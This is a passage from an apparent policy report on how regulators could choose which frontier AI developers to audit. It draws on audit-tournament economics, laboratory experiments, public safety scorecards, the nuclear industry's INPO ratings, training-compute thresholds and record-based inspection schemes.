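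The incentives explain why this could happen. Suppose the programme's good name is worth $5 million to each member and following the codes costs $3 million. A member that follows the codes gains $2 million, while one that ignores them gains $5 million, as long as nobody checks. A company with a poor reputation may value the name most. The comparison does not support the idea that membership made companies better, though it does not prove that membership made them worse, since those that joined may have had harder problems to fix.

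The association later required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. The White House accord includes external auditors from the start, but they report their findings only to the boards. The public therefore cannot tell which of the six companies are complying with the accord, even though all of them can cite it.

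## Comparing developers to decide whom to audit

A regulator that can carry out only one thorough audit a year has to choose which developer to examine. It could compare the developers' reports and audit the one that seems to have left out the most. Economists call this an audit tournament, because the firms compete to avoid the audit. Drawing lots would instead give a developer with a great deal to hide the same chance of an audit as one with nothing to hide.

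### How an audit tournament works

Suppose four developers must each report how often their internal AI agents broke a safety rule during the year. The regulator has its own rough estimate of each figure, based perhaps on information from cloud providers and former staff. It subtracts each reported figure from its estimate and audits the developer with the largest shortfall.

| Developer | True number of incidents | Number reported | Regulator's estimate | Shortfall |
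|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 26 | 28 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 25 | 37 | 12 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The regulator audits C, which hid 15 incidents. If it had chosen at random, C would have had only a 25% chance of an audit. The estimates are too rough to rank the other three correctly. A reported everything but looks worse than B and D, which both hid something.

A developer deciding how much to hide doesn't know what the regulator's estimate will be. Suppose the estimate can be wrong by up to ten incidents in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, and the other three developers report honestly. A developer that hides x incidents, up to 20, then has this chance of an audit:

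x/20 + (1 − (x/20)⁴)/4.

The first term is the chance that its shortfall is larger than any honest rival's could be. The second is the chance that its shortfall is within the rivals' range but is still the largest of the four.

| Incidents hidden | Chance of an audit if the regulator draws lots | Chance of an audit in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |
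| 10 | 25% | 73% |
| 20 | 25% | 100% |

Suppose a developer gains $20 million by hiding ten incidents but forfeits that gain if caught, and an audit always uncovers the incidents. If the regulator chooses one developer to audit at random, the penalty must exceed $60 million to deter the developer from hiding them. If the regulator uses the tournament to choose which one to audit, a penalty above about $7 million is enough. If an audit uncovers the hidden incidents only half the time, these figures rise to $140 million and about $35 million.

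If all four developers hide ten incidents, each is back to a 25% chance of being audited. But each can lower its chance by hiding slightly fewer incidents than the others, and this competition pushes all of them towards fuller reports.

### What happened in the laboratory

In *Environmental compliance through endogenous audit mechanisms*, Gilpatric, McKee and Vossler (2009) described two versions of the idea. In one, the regulator ranks the firms and audits a fixed number from the bottom. In the other, which they called a yardstick, a firm's chance of an audit rises with the gap between its report and the average of the other firms' reports. They calculated that both should produce fuller disclosure than random audits, even where random audits would be too rare to produce any compliance. An audit can be costly in itself, so a firm may want to avoid standing out even if fines are low. This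 would apply to an AI developer that had to host a review team for several weeks.

The same three economists tested both versions in experiments, published as *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (2011). Among other things, they varied the chance of an audit and the penalty for hiding emissions. Oestreich (2012) reports in *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* that the results broadly confirmed the theory. They also suggested that competition might explain why most firms comply most of the time in many industries where audits are rare and expected penalties are low.

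In *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) put 120 students into groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, students chose how many units to produce, up to 40. They earned one experimental dollar for each unit produced and paid 70 cents for each unit they reported. A computer then audited two students in each group. In half of the groups, it chose them at random. In the other half, it estimated each student's output with a random error of up to 17 units and audited the two whose reports fell furthest below its estimates.

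Hiding one more unit saved a student 70 cents. Under random audits, it also increased the fine that the student had a 40% chance of paying, and the expected added cost equalled the saving at 21 hidden units. In the tournament, each extra hidden unit also raised the chance of an audit by 1/34, or about 3 percentage points, so the added cost equalled the saving at 8.9 units. In both versions, students hid fewer units than these amounts.

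| | Random audits | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted hidden output | 21 | 8.9 |
| Average hidden output | About 15 | About 4 |
| Average in the last five rounds | About 19 | About 4.5 |
| Share of students who hid something in a typical round | About 80% | About 74% |
| Average hidden output of students who were audited | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The tournament reduced the amount students hid, but it did not significantly change how many of them hid something. That would be a good result for pollution, where the harm depends on the total amount emitted. It would be much less reassuring for AI if developers stopped hiding dozens of minor incidents but continued to hide one dangerous model.

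The last row shows that audits uncovered less in the tournament, because there was less to uncover. A regulator judged by what its audits found would therefore look worse for using a tournament.

Being audited can also affect what people do next. In many laboratory studies, people who have just been audited assume another audit is unlikely and start to cheat more. Kasper and Rablen (2022), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, found that this depends on how the authority chooses whom to audit. An audit made people think another was less likely when the choice did not depend on what they reported. But when people could reduce their risk of another audit by reporting more income, they learned to do so, and compliance rose after an audit.

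### What firms know about one another

Cason and colleagues also tested whether exposure would shame students into honesty. Every student learned what the others in the group had reported. In half of the groups, students also saw photographs of one another, along with the true output and fine of anyone the computer had audited. The added exposure made no significant difference to how much they produced or hid. In a questionnaire afterwards, 30% said that the fear of detection and fines had been extremely important to their reports, while only 7% said the same of how they appeared to the group. In a tournament, a student who hides output also makes the computer less likely to audit the others, which may have weakened any disapproval.

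The effect was different when participants learned of their rivals' actions before deciding what to report. *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* (Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà, 2021) describes an online experiment in which 131 participants played seven rounds in groups of three, with new partners each round. Each participant chose a level of polluting activity from 0 to 100, then reported a level to the regulator, which audited one participant per group. Participants lost 2.5 points for each unit they reported and 3 points for each unreported unit that an audit revealed. Under random audits, they therefore lost an average of 1 point per unreported unit, so a participant who cared only about money would have reported nothing.

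| Audits | Participants saw rivals' activity before reporting | Actual activity | Reported activity | Unreported activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 90 | 25 | 64 |
| Random | Yes | 90 | 27 | 63 |
| Competitive | No | 88 | 68 | 20 |
| Competitive | Yes | 84 | 56 | 28 |

Competitive audits made reports far more truthful, but they lowered the activity itself only when participants could see what their rivals had done. In theory, this is because rivals who see a firm pollute more expect it to report more, so they raise their own reports to avoid falling to the bottom of the ranking. This increases the first firm's chance of an audit, which makes polluting more expensive. Activity still did not fall to 75, which was both the theory's prediction and the best level for society.

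Participants who could see their rivals' activity also hid more of their own, 28 units compared with 20. The theory predicted a much larger difference, 64 units to 26. A regulator trying to control pollution may accept the extra hiding in exchange for lower emissions, but it is a drawback for one trying to uncover hidden breaches. However, AI developers mostly cannot see one another's internal tests, so they are closer to the participants who knew nothing about their rivals.

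### Collusion, small groups and poor estimates

Developers could defeat a tournament by agreeing to hide the same number of incidents. In the example with four developers, suppose that each hidden incident is worth $2 million, and that a developer caught by an audit forfeits its gains and pays a $50 million fine. If all four hide ten incidents, each earns $2.5 million on average. But if one breaks the agreement and hides only five, its chance of an audit falls from 25% to 8%, and it earns $5.3 million on average. Each of the other three then has a 31% chance of an audit and loses $1.5 million on average. The agreement is therefore hard to maintain unless the developers can detect when one of them breaks it and punish that developer later.

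Goeschl and colleagues saw no sign of participants colluding to report nothing, but their participants never met the same partner twice and so had little chance to collude. The experiment by Cason and colleagues is a better test, since its groups stayed together for 25 rounds and saw one another's reports after each. Hiding stayed low throughout. But the participants were students earning about $20 each, whereas the leaders of a few AI companies meet regularly and have far more at stake.

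Having few developers is a problem even if they don't collude. Suppose everyone expects one of the four to hide 40 incidents. The regulator will certainly audit that developer, so the other three could hide up to 20 each without risk. The developer hiding 40 also has no reason to hide slightly fewer, because it will be audited anyway.

A regulator can reduce this problem by using the ranking to adjust each developer's chance of an audit, without letting it fully determine who is audited. Oestreich gives an example of two similar factories, where one reports releasing 3 million litres of a toxic substance and the other reports 9 million. If the regulator would otherwise audit each with a 4% probability, it could raise the first factory's chance to 6% and lower the second's to 2%. A harsher rule would give the first factory the whole 8% and the second none. In theory, the harsher rule makes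 reports more accurate than random audits do but leads to more pollution, while the milder rule improves both. For AI developers, a regulator could draw lots in half of all years, so that each of the four always had at least a 12.5% chance of an audit.

The tournament also depends on how accurate the regulator's estimates are. If the estimates in the example could be wrong by up to 100 incidents instead of ten, a developer that hid ten would have a 30% chance of an audit, barely above the 25% it would face in a lottery.

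Sometimes the regulator has no estimate and can rank firms only by what they report. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2025), in *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information*, studied this in a tax experiment with 200 participants, each of whom received a random income of up to 200 Czech crowns per round. Participants declared an average of 53 crowns under random audits, 63 when audits targeted people who declared less than others in their group, and 71 when audits targeted people who had hidden more of their income than others.

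Ranking people by their declared incomes made them more honest, but it directed audits at the wrong people. A poor person who declared everything could look more suspicious than a rich one who declared half. This targeting did not raise expected revenue from taxes and fines significantly above the level under random audits, but targeting that used information about true incomes did. Similarly, a small, careful AI developer that had few incidents and reported them all could attract an audit, while a larger company that reported 30 of its 100 incidents could appear open.

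Tax authorities account for differences between taxpayers by comparing people in similar circumstances. A regulator can also adjust for size, for example by counting incidents per million hours of agent activity. Some differences may matter less. In a theoretical model in *Three Essays on Strategic Misreporting*, Song found that a tournament still reduces misreporting when firms differ in their reporting costs. But there are too few frontier developers to sort into groups of similar companies, and a developer can make itself look safer by understating its incidents or overstating its agent hours.

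Undeclared activity may be the hardest problem for a tournament. If the regulator has never heard of a model, the regulator's estimate will probably leave out that model's incidents, just as the developer's report does. The developer's shortfall will then look small, and the regulator will audit a rival instead. A company that hides a breach well enough to keep it out of the estimate is therefore safer from an audit in a tournament than in a lottery. This is a strong reason to keep some audits random even when the estimates seem good.

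With so few developers, a regulator might audit them all, as Illinois plans to do from 2028. The regulator could then use a tournament to decide which company gets a longer visit or an embedded team. *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance* (Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu, 2015) tested a related design in which firms compete to avoid being targeted in future audits, and found that it improved on simple random audits.

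### What public scorecards measure

None of the laws that apply to frontier developers uses a tournament, but several organisations already compare developers in public.

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. For each question, a company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes, and no point if the documents were inadequate or the researchers could not find any.

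The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of these zeros may reflect poor security, but a company may also have good reasons not to publish details of its defences. The commitment also hardly applied to some of the 16, because they mostly don't develop models.

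Wang and colleagues scored companies without using leaks, press reports or outside analysis, partly out of fairness, since each company could then control its own score by choosing what to publish. This also meant that evidence of a breach could not lower a company's score unless the company published it. The researchers acknowledged that a company might keep a commitment without publishing proof, and recommended that future commitments require companies to report their actions in a form others can verify.

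Another kind of scorecard rates the quality of companies' promises. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria for managing risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so even the highest-scoring framework fell far short of the standard. A high score would mean that a company had written good rules, whether or not it followed them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first among nine companies with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

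Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. This was the only area in which no company received an F, and the best grade was a B+. In "existential safety", the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed.

The index also uses companies' answers to a survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies first answered it for the December 2025 edition. The survey can reveal unpublished facts, but the answers are self-reported. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

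An audit tournament compares a company's report with an independent estimate of the truth, which a scorecard based on public documents doesn't provide. Suppose a developer publishes a policy of recording everyone who copies its model weights, then switches off the recording system to save money. Its score stays the same, while a rival that records every copy but publishes nothing about it gets no credit. A regulator that audited the company with the lowest score would audit the rival, and other companies would learn to publish more policies.

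Scorecards are much better at detecting openly weakened promises than hidden breaches, because the old and new versions of a promise are both public. Reviewers for the July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, Axios reported. Someone reviewing only one of these companies might have treated the change as that company's own decision, but comparing the four showed a broader retreat in the industry.

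### Confidential ratings in the nuclear industry

The American nuclear industry has privately compared its members for more than four decades. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work, interview employees and check equipment. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives learn how one another's plants have done. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed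 the executives the latest ratings, company by company.

Embarrassment in front of peers had little effect in the experiment with photographs, but a chief executive with a career and a reputation to protect may mind it more than a student does. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets a plant's premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can fine a plant or shut it down.

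INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had little effect for years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment, and the chief executive and the president left within months. Peer pressure seems to have worked here only after the regulator acted.

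INPO can also miss a dangerous fault that a company is hiding, even with regular visits by knowledgeable peers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, and neither INPO's teams nor the government's inspectors had caught it. The operator later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission about the condition of the plant, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million.

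American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to tell how much, because the government also tightened its rules and stronger companies bought poorly run plants.

AI developers lack most of the conditions that helped INPO. When it was founded, most electric utilities were regional monopolies, so a company lost nothing by helping another run its plant better. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers in. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that the offshore oil industry create a safety body modelled partly on INPO, but saw a similar difficulty because oil companies compete and guard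 their technology. An AI version could use independent engineers instead of rivals' staff, though these engineers would know less about how other developers handle the same problems.

Nuclear companies also share the cost of one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, federal law requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute. AI developers have no such arrangement. A disaster at one company might bring stricter laws for all of them, which gives them some common interest in safety, but a smaller failure may simply send customers to a rival.

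A peer evaluator could also miss the companies that most needed evaluating if it attracted mainly those that already disclosed the most. When Wang and colleagues scored developers on the White House commitments, the six highest scorers were the six developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. xAI was not a member. No insurer has comparable influence over AI developers, and no American regulator has the nuclear commission's power to stop them from operating.

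Confidentiality would be easier to copy. INPO gave some of its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the understanding that the commission would not release them. A public interest group sued to obtain them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them secret. A similar arrangement for AI would let a regulator see how developers compare without exposing their weaknesses to the public. But if the regulator used the ratings to decide whom to audit, developers would have a reason to be less open with the evaluators.

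## Setting the level of scrutiny by risk and past record

A regulator can sort developers into tiers and give each tier a fixed amount of scrutiny, instead of ranking developers every year. A developer then knows roughly what to expect, whatever its rivals report. The regulator could base the tiers on a developer's size, the risk its models seem to pose, or its past conduct.

### Thresholds for computing and revenue

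California, New York and Illinois set stricter rules for larger developers. All three define a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations, such as multiplications) to train, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, must report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new frontier model. The company counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and, in Illinois, pay for an annual audit.

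Legislators narrowed these tiers as they revised the laws. In response to opponents, California legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. An earlier New York text, published by the New York State Senate, included some models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers). The Senate's final text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York also replaced its computing-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test.

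The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it, and can change the threshold without a new law.

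### Why computing is a weak guide to risk

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If Kaplan counted operations as the three state laws do, those models are not frontier models under any of them.

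Anthropic would still be a frontier developer as long as it had trained at least one model above the threshold. But its legal duties apply only to frontier models, so it would not have to publish a report when it released one of the smaller models or cover them in its framework. California and Illinois "encourage" developers to report serious incidents that involve models below the threshold, but none of the three states requires it. A company that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under these laws, however capable the models were.

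Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had warned about this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their example was OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from "thinking" longer before they answer, and the computing they use while answering does not count towards the threshold.

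Better training methods weaken the threshold further. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take only 10^26 in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model without crossing the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expected this problem to ease as computing grew, because the most powerful models of the next few years would probably pass any threshold set in 2025. They worried that the law would then cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But Kaplan's statement suggests that the threshold was still missing important models at the end of 2026, at least at Anthropic. Kaplan also said that public estimates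 of the computing used to train Claude had typically been too high, so outsiders may not be able to tell which models the laws cover.

Even the developer may find it hard to calculate the total computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data, or used in a training run that failed and had to restart. They also ask how to treat a small model whose design came from a larger model that the law covers. A regulator could answer these questions, but it would have to keep revising the answers as training methods changed.

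One proposal would regulate companies according to their total spending on AI research or computing. A company's annual budget is easier to audit than the operations behind one model, and it covers activity that never leads to a release. Revenue is less suitable because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product might train a very dangerous model and still count as small. A spending threshold would cover that laboratory, but it might also cover a company that spends heavily on harmless systems, and it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous one.

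### Staying just below a line

Any sharp threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below. Suppose crossing the threshold would cost a developer $5 million a year in audits and reports, and the last tenth of a planned training run would bring in $3 million. The developer would make more money by stopping early. Society loses little if the smaller model is safer, but the developer may find another way to make it just as capable.

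Companies respond to regulatory thresholds in other fields. French law places many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and economists have found unusually many firms with 49.

A company can also divide its work so that no single part exceeds the threshold. The state laws partly prevent this by adding affiliates' revenue together and counting later modifications as part of a model's training. But affiliates must be under common control, so a laboratory that a much larger company funds but does not control counts only its own revenue. The laws also do not specify how to count closely related models that share research, data or outputs.

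Regulators can reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold by increasing duties gradually, so that crossing any one threshold matters less. They can also use discretion, as the Commission can when it designates a model below its threshold. Discretion makes the rule harder to plan around, but it also makes it harder for honest companies to know their duties. Under California's law, the Department of Technology looks for definitions that let developers tell, before training begins, whether the law will cover them.

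### Assessed risk and models used only inside the company

Tiering by assessed risk avoids some of these problems, because the tiers depend on what a model can do and how people use it. A regulator might give more scrutiny to a developer whose model can help with biological weapons, or whose agents can change the company's own code without human approval.

Most of the evidence for a risk assessment comes from the developer. A developer that tests a model carelessly and misses a dangerous ability ends up in a lower tier of scrutiny. A regulator could remove this incentive for careless testing by treating an untested model as high-risk until the developer shows otherwise. The regulator would still need to check the quality of the tests, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

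Models that only staff use are especially easy to miss. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that developers often use internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. These may also have access that no customer would get, such as permission to start training runs. A developer's riskiest system may therefore be one it has never released.

The state laws do cover some internal use. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines the word. The European Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, yet its definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use. A developer might call an agent a research project even if it writes half the company's code. Kwon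 and Casper credit the Code of Practice with trying to close this gap by requiring signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life.

Internal systems also change more often than products do. A company may retrain one every week or connect it to new tools without a release that would prompt a new assessment. As with released models, the developer largely decides which changes are big enough to require one.

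Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular because regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could force companies to provide it. If a regulator based tiers only on released models, a developer could lower its tier by keeping its strongest model private. The tier should therefore depend on the developer's most capable model, released or not. The regulator would need evidence that an unreleased model exists, perhaps from computing records.

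### How future inspections can replace large fines

Past conduct is the third possible basis for tiers, and current law hardly uses it. New York and Illinois allow larger fines for repeat violations, but Illinois's annual audit will cover every large developer regardless of its record.

The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 why a regulator might inspect firms with bad records more often. He was trying to explain why most American firms complied with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. If an inspector catches a firm in the lenient group in a breach, the regulator moves it to the strict group. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back.

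Suppose each firm in the lenient group has a 10% chance of being inspected each year, and each firm in the strict group has an 80% chance. Inspections always reveal a breach if there is one, and the fine is $1 million in both groups. A firm that passes a strict inspection has a 50% chance of returning to the lenient group. Firms value next year's money at 90% of this year's.

A firm that breaches every year pays an average of $100,000 a year in the lenient group and $800,000 in the strict group. Being in the strict group therefore costs it an extra $700,000 this year. It will face the same disadvantage next year, unless an inspector would have caught it in the lenient group anyway. There is a 90% chance that this would not have happened, so the total disadvantage, D, is

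D = $0.7 million + 0.9 × 0.9 × D,

which gives about $3.7 million.

Now suppose this firm is in the strict group. If it commits a breach, it will pay $800,000 in fines on average and lose a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of returning to the lenient group. That chance is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × $3.7 million, or about $1.3 million, so the firm will comply if doing so costs less than about $2.1 million a year. If every firm were in one group, a $1 million fine could not make this firm spend more than $1 million on compliance, even if inspection were certain.

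In general, if the inspection rates are p₁ and p₂, the fine is F, the chance of returning after a clean inspection is u, and firms value next year's money at β (beta) times this year's, a firm in the strict group complies when its yearly cost of compliance is below

p₂F + β × u × p₂ × (p₂ − p₁)F / (1 − β(1 − p₁)).

The threat of being moved gives a much weaker incentive to comply to a firm that is still in the lenient group. In the example, such a firm complies only if compliance costs less than the average fine it faces there, which is $100,000 a year. A firm with a compliance cost of $1 million complies in only 20% of years. It breaches until an inspector catches it, pays the fine, complies until it returns to the lenient group, and then breaches again.

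The regulator can keep firms complying for longer by making the group under strict scrutiny harder to leave. But firms then have less to gain from a clean inspection, so fewer of them will try to pass one.

| Chance that a clean inspection ends strict treatment | Highest compliance cost at which a firm complies in the strict group | Share of years in which a firm just below that cost complies | Share of years in which it is inspected |
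|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.5 million | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | $2.1 million | 20% | 24% |
| 10% | $1.1 million | 56% | 49% |

For an AI developer, the threat could be stronger than these figures suggest, because a thorough review is expensive even for a company that passes. Suppose each inspection costs the developer $5 million in fees and staff time. Even a developer that always complies would then want to avoid the strict group. With the 50% chance of return, a developer in the lenient group would comply if compliance cost up to about $785,000, rather than $100,000. This is still far below the $20 million that a breach was worth in earlier examples.

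### Entering the strict group at random

In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) found a cheaper way to get the same result. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and inspects no firms in the lenient group. A firm can leave the strict group only by passing an inspection.

Suppose each firm in the lenient group has a 16% chance a year of moving to the strict group, where the inspection rate is 64%. The fine is still $1 million, and a firm that passes an inspection in the strict group always returns to the lenient group. Firms again spend 20% of years in the strict group, and comply there if compliance costs less than about $2.2 million a year. But the regulator inspects the average firm in 13% of years, compared with 24% in the version of Harrington's scheme with a 50% chance of return.

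The saving comes from not inspecting firms in the lenient group. Inspections there do little to change a middling firm's behaviour, since it breaches in that group anyway. Friesen's scheme achieves the same mixture of compliance and breaches without them.

This may be acceptable for routine pollution, where cutting breaches by a fifth is useful, but it would be a poor way to supervise a developer that could cause a disaster in a year when it is in the lenient group. Friesen also shows that neither form of targeting has any advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, because the expected fine in the lenient group must then exceed the cost of complying, just as it must without groups. The model assumes that inspections cost firms nothing. If reviews are expensive for developers, the threat of more of them can help, but only up to a point.

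### Laboratory tests of targeting by record

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006). In each round, a student chose either to comply at a known cost or to risk a fine. Students in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. Those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A student in the lenient group moved to the strict group if an inspection revealed a violation.

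The cost of complying and the chance of leaving the strict group varied between games. The table shows how often students in the strict group chose not to comply.

| Cost of complying | Chance that a clean inspection ends strict treatment | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
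| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

The rows with a compliance cost of 200 are the best test of the theory. The average fine for a violation was only 150, so a student who ignored the future would always have violated. Students chose to comply 63% of the time when a clean inspection was very likely to end strict treatment, and 51% of the time when it was unlikely to. The prospect of leaving the strict group did affect behaviour, but much less than the theory predicted, which was a fall in compliance from 100% to zero.

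In the lenient group, students violated 73% to 93% of the time in the games where the theory predicted they always would. Cason and Gangadharan found that the results fitted well with a model in which people usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when those mistakes cost them more money. Risk aversion did not explain the pattern. Neither did a few very honest or very dishonest students, since every student violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time.

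An earlier experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) compared Harrington's scheme with Friesen's and with simple random audits. Cason and Gangadharan report that participants under Harrington's scheme complied 12% of the time in the lenient group and 75% in the strict group. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, but neither scheme was better on every measure, because more compliance generally took more inspections.

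There is less evidence from real firms. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which regulators inspected a mill more often for three to six months after finding a violation. A study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly. Researchers studying these industries usually do not know whether uninspected sites complied.

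These results suggest that a regulator should set inspection rates that give a developer more than a slight incentive to comply. Many students broke the rules even when complying was clearly more profitable. A large company may calculate better than a student, but its staff can also make mistakes or misjudge how long strict treatment will last.

### When a clean record hides a breach

Harrington's scheme works much less well for hidden breaches, because a developer that conceals them successfully keeps a clean record. Suppose an inspection finds a concealed breach only one time in five. A developer in the lenient group that breaches every year then has a 2% chance of being caught each year (0.1 × 0.2), and an 82% chance of still having a clean record after ten years.

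Concealment also helps a developer leave the strict group. With an 80% inspection rate, a developer that keeps breaching its obligations while in that group has a 16% chance a year of being caught and a 64% chance of passing an inspection. Half of those passes return it to the lenient group, so it is twice as likely to move there as to be fined. With concealment, the highest compliance cost that a developer in the strict group would accept falls from $2.1 million to about $185,000.

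A badly designed record can also discourage developers from reporting their own faults. If the regulator moves a developer from the lenient group to the strict one for reporting a failed safeguard, the developer faces years of extra inspections that it could probably have avoided by saying nothing. The regulator should therefore distinguish between faults that a developer reported promptly and faults that an inspector had to uncover. It should also count conduct that is harder to hide than the breach itself, such as missing logs, refused requests or declarations that prove wrong.

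Another improvement is to audit a developer's earlier conduct after catching a breach. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 tax experiment by James Alm and colleagues in which catching an evader led to audits of either later years or earlier ones. Participants complied less when the extra audits covered later years, because they could cheat until caught and then comply until the extra audits ended, whereas they could not go back and correct earlier years. Auditing the past is often impossible with pollution, since an inspector can't measure last year's emissions from a chimney. It could work for AI developers if they keep reliable logs of training runs, tests and internal use.

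In theory, a regulator can greatly reduce violations by placing the worst offenders in a third group that stays under strict scrutiny permanently. But if inspectors sometimes accuse innocent firms, every firm will eventually end up in that group, and the grouping will no longer separate the worst offenders from the rest. A developer should be able to challenge a finding and, after enough thorough and clean reviews, leave the group.

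### Inspectors' discretion in Gujarat

Inspectors may know more about firms than the firms' official records show. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested how much this knowledge was worth, using an experiment on 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator roughly doubled inspections for a randomly chosen group of plants. It had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing which plants to visit.

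The extra visits improved compliance only slightly. They found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself, and the regulator mostly reserved costly penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases. An extra visit therefore brought little risk of serious punishment for many plants.

Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. They estimated that half of the plants would receive less than one discretionary inspection a year, while those that seemed dirtiest might receive ten. In the model, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not directly compare a fully random system with a fully discretionary one.

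The study is good evidence against replacing all targeted inspections with random ones. But even the Gujarat regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and an AI regulator would probably know less. Neighbours can complain about smoke and dirty water, but a concealed test result may leave no outward sign, so inspectors could easily spend their time on the developer with the most visible problems. Discretion over whom to inspect can also hide bias if a regulator has close ties to a company or wants to punish one that the government dislikes.

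### Different plans for different countries

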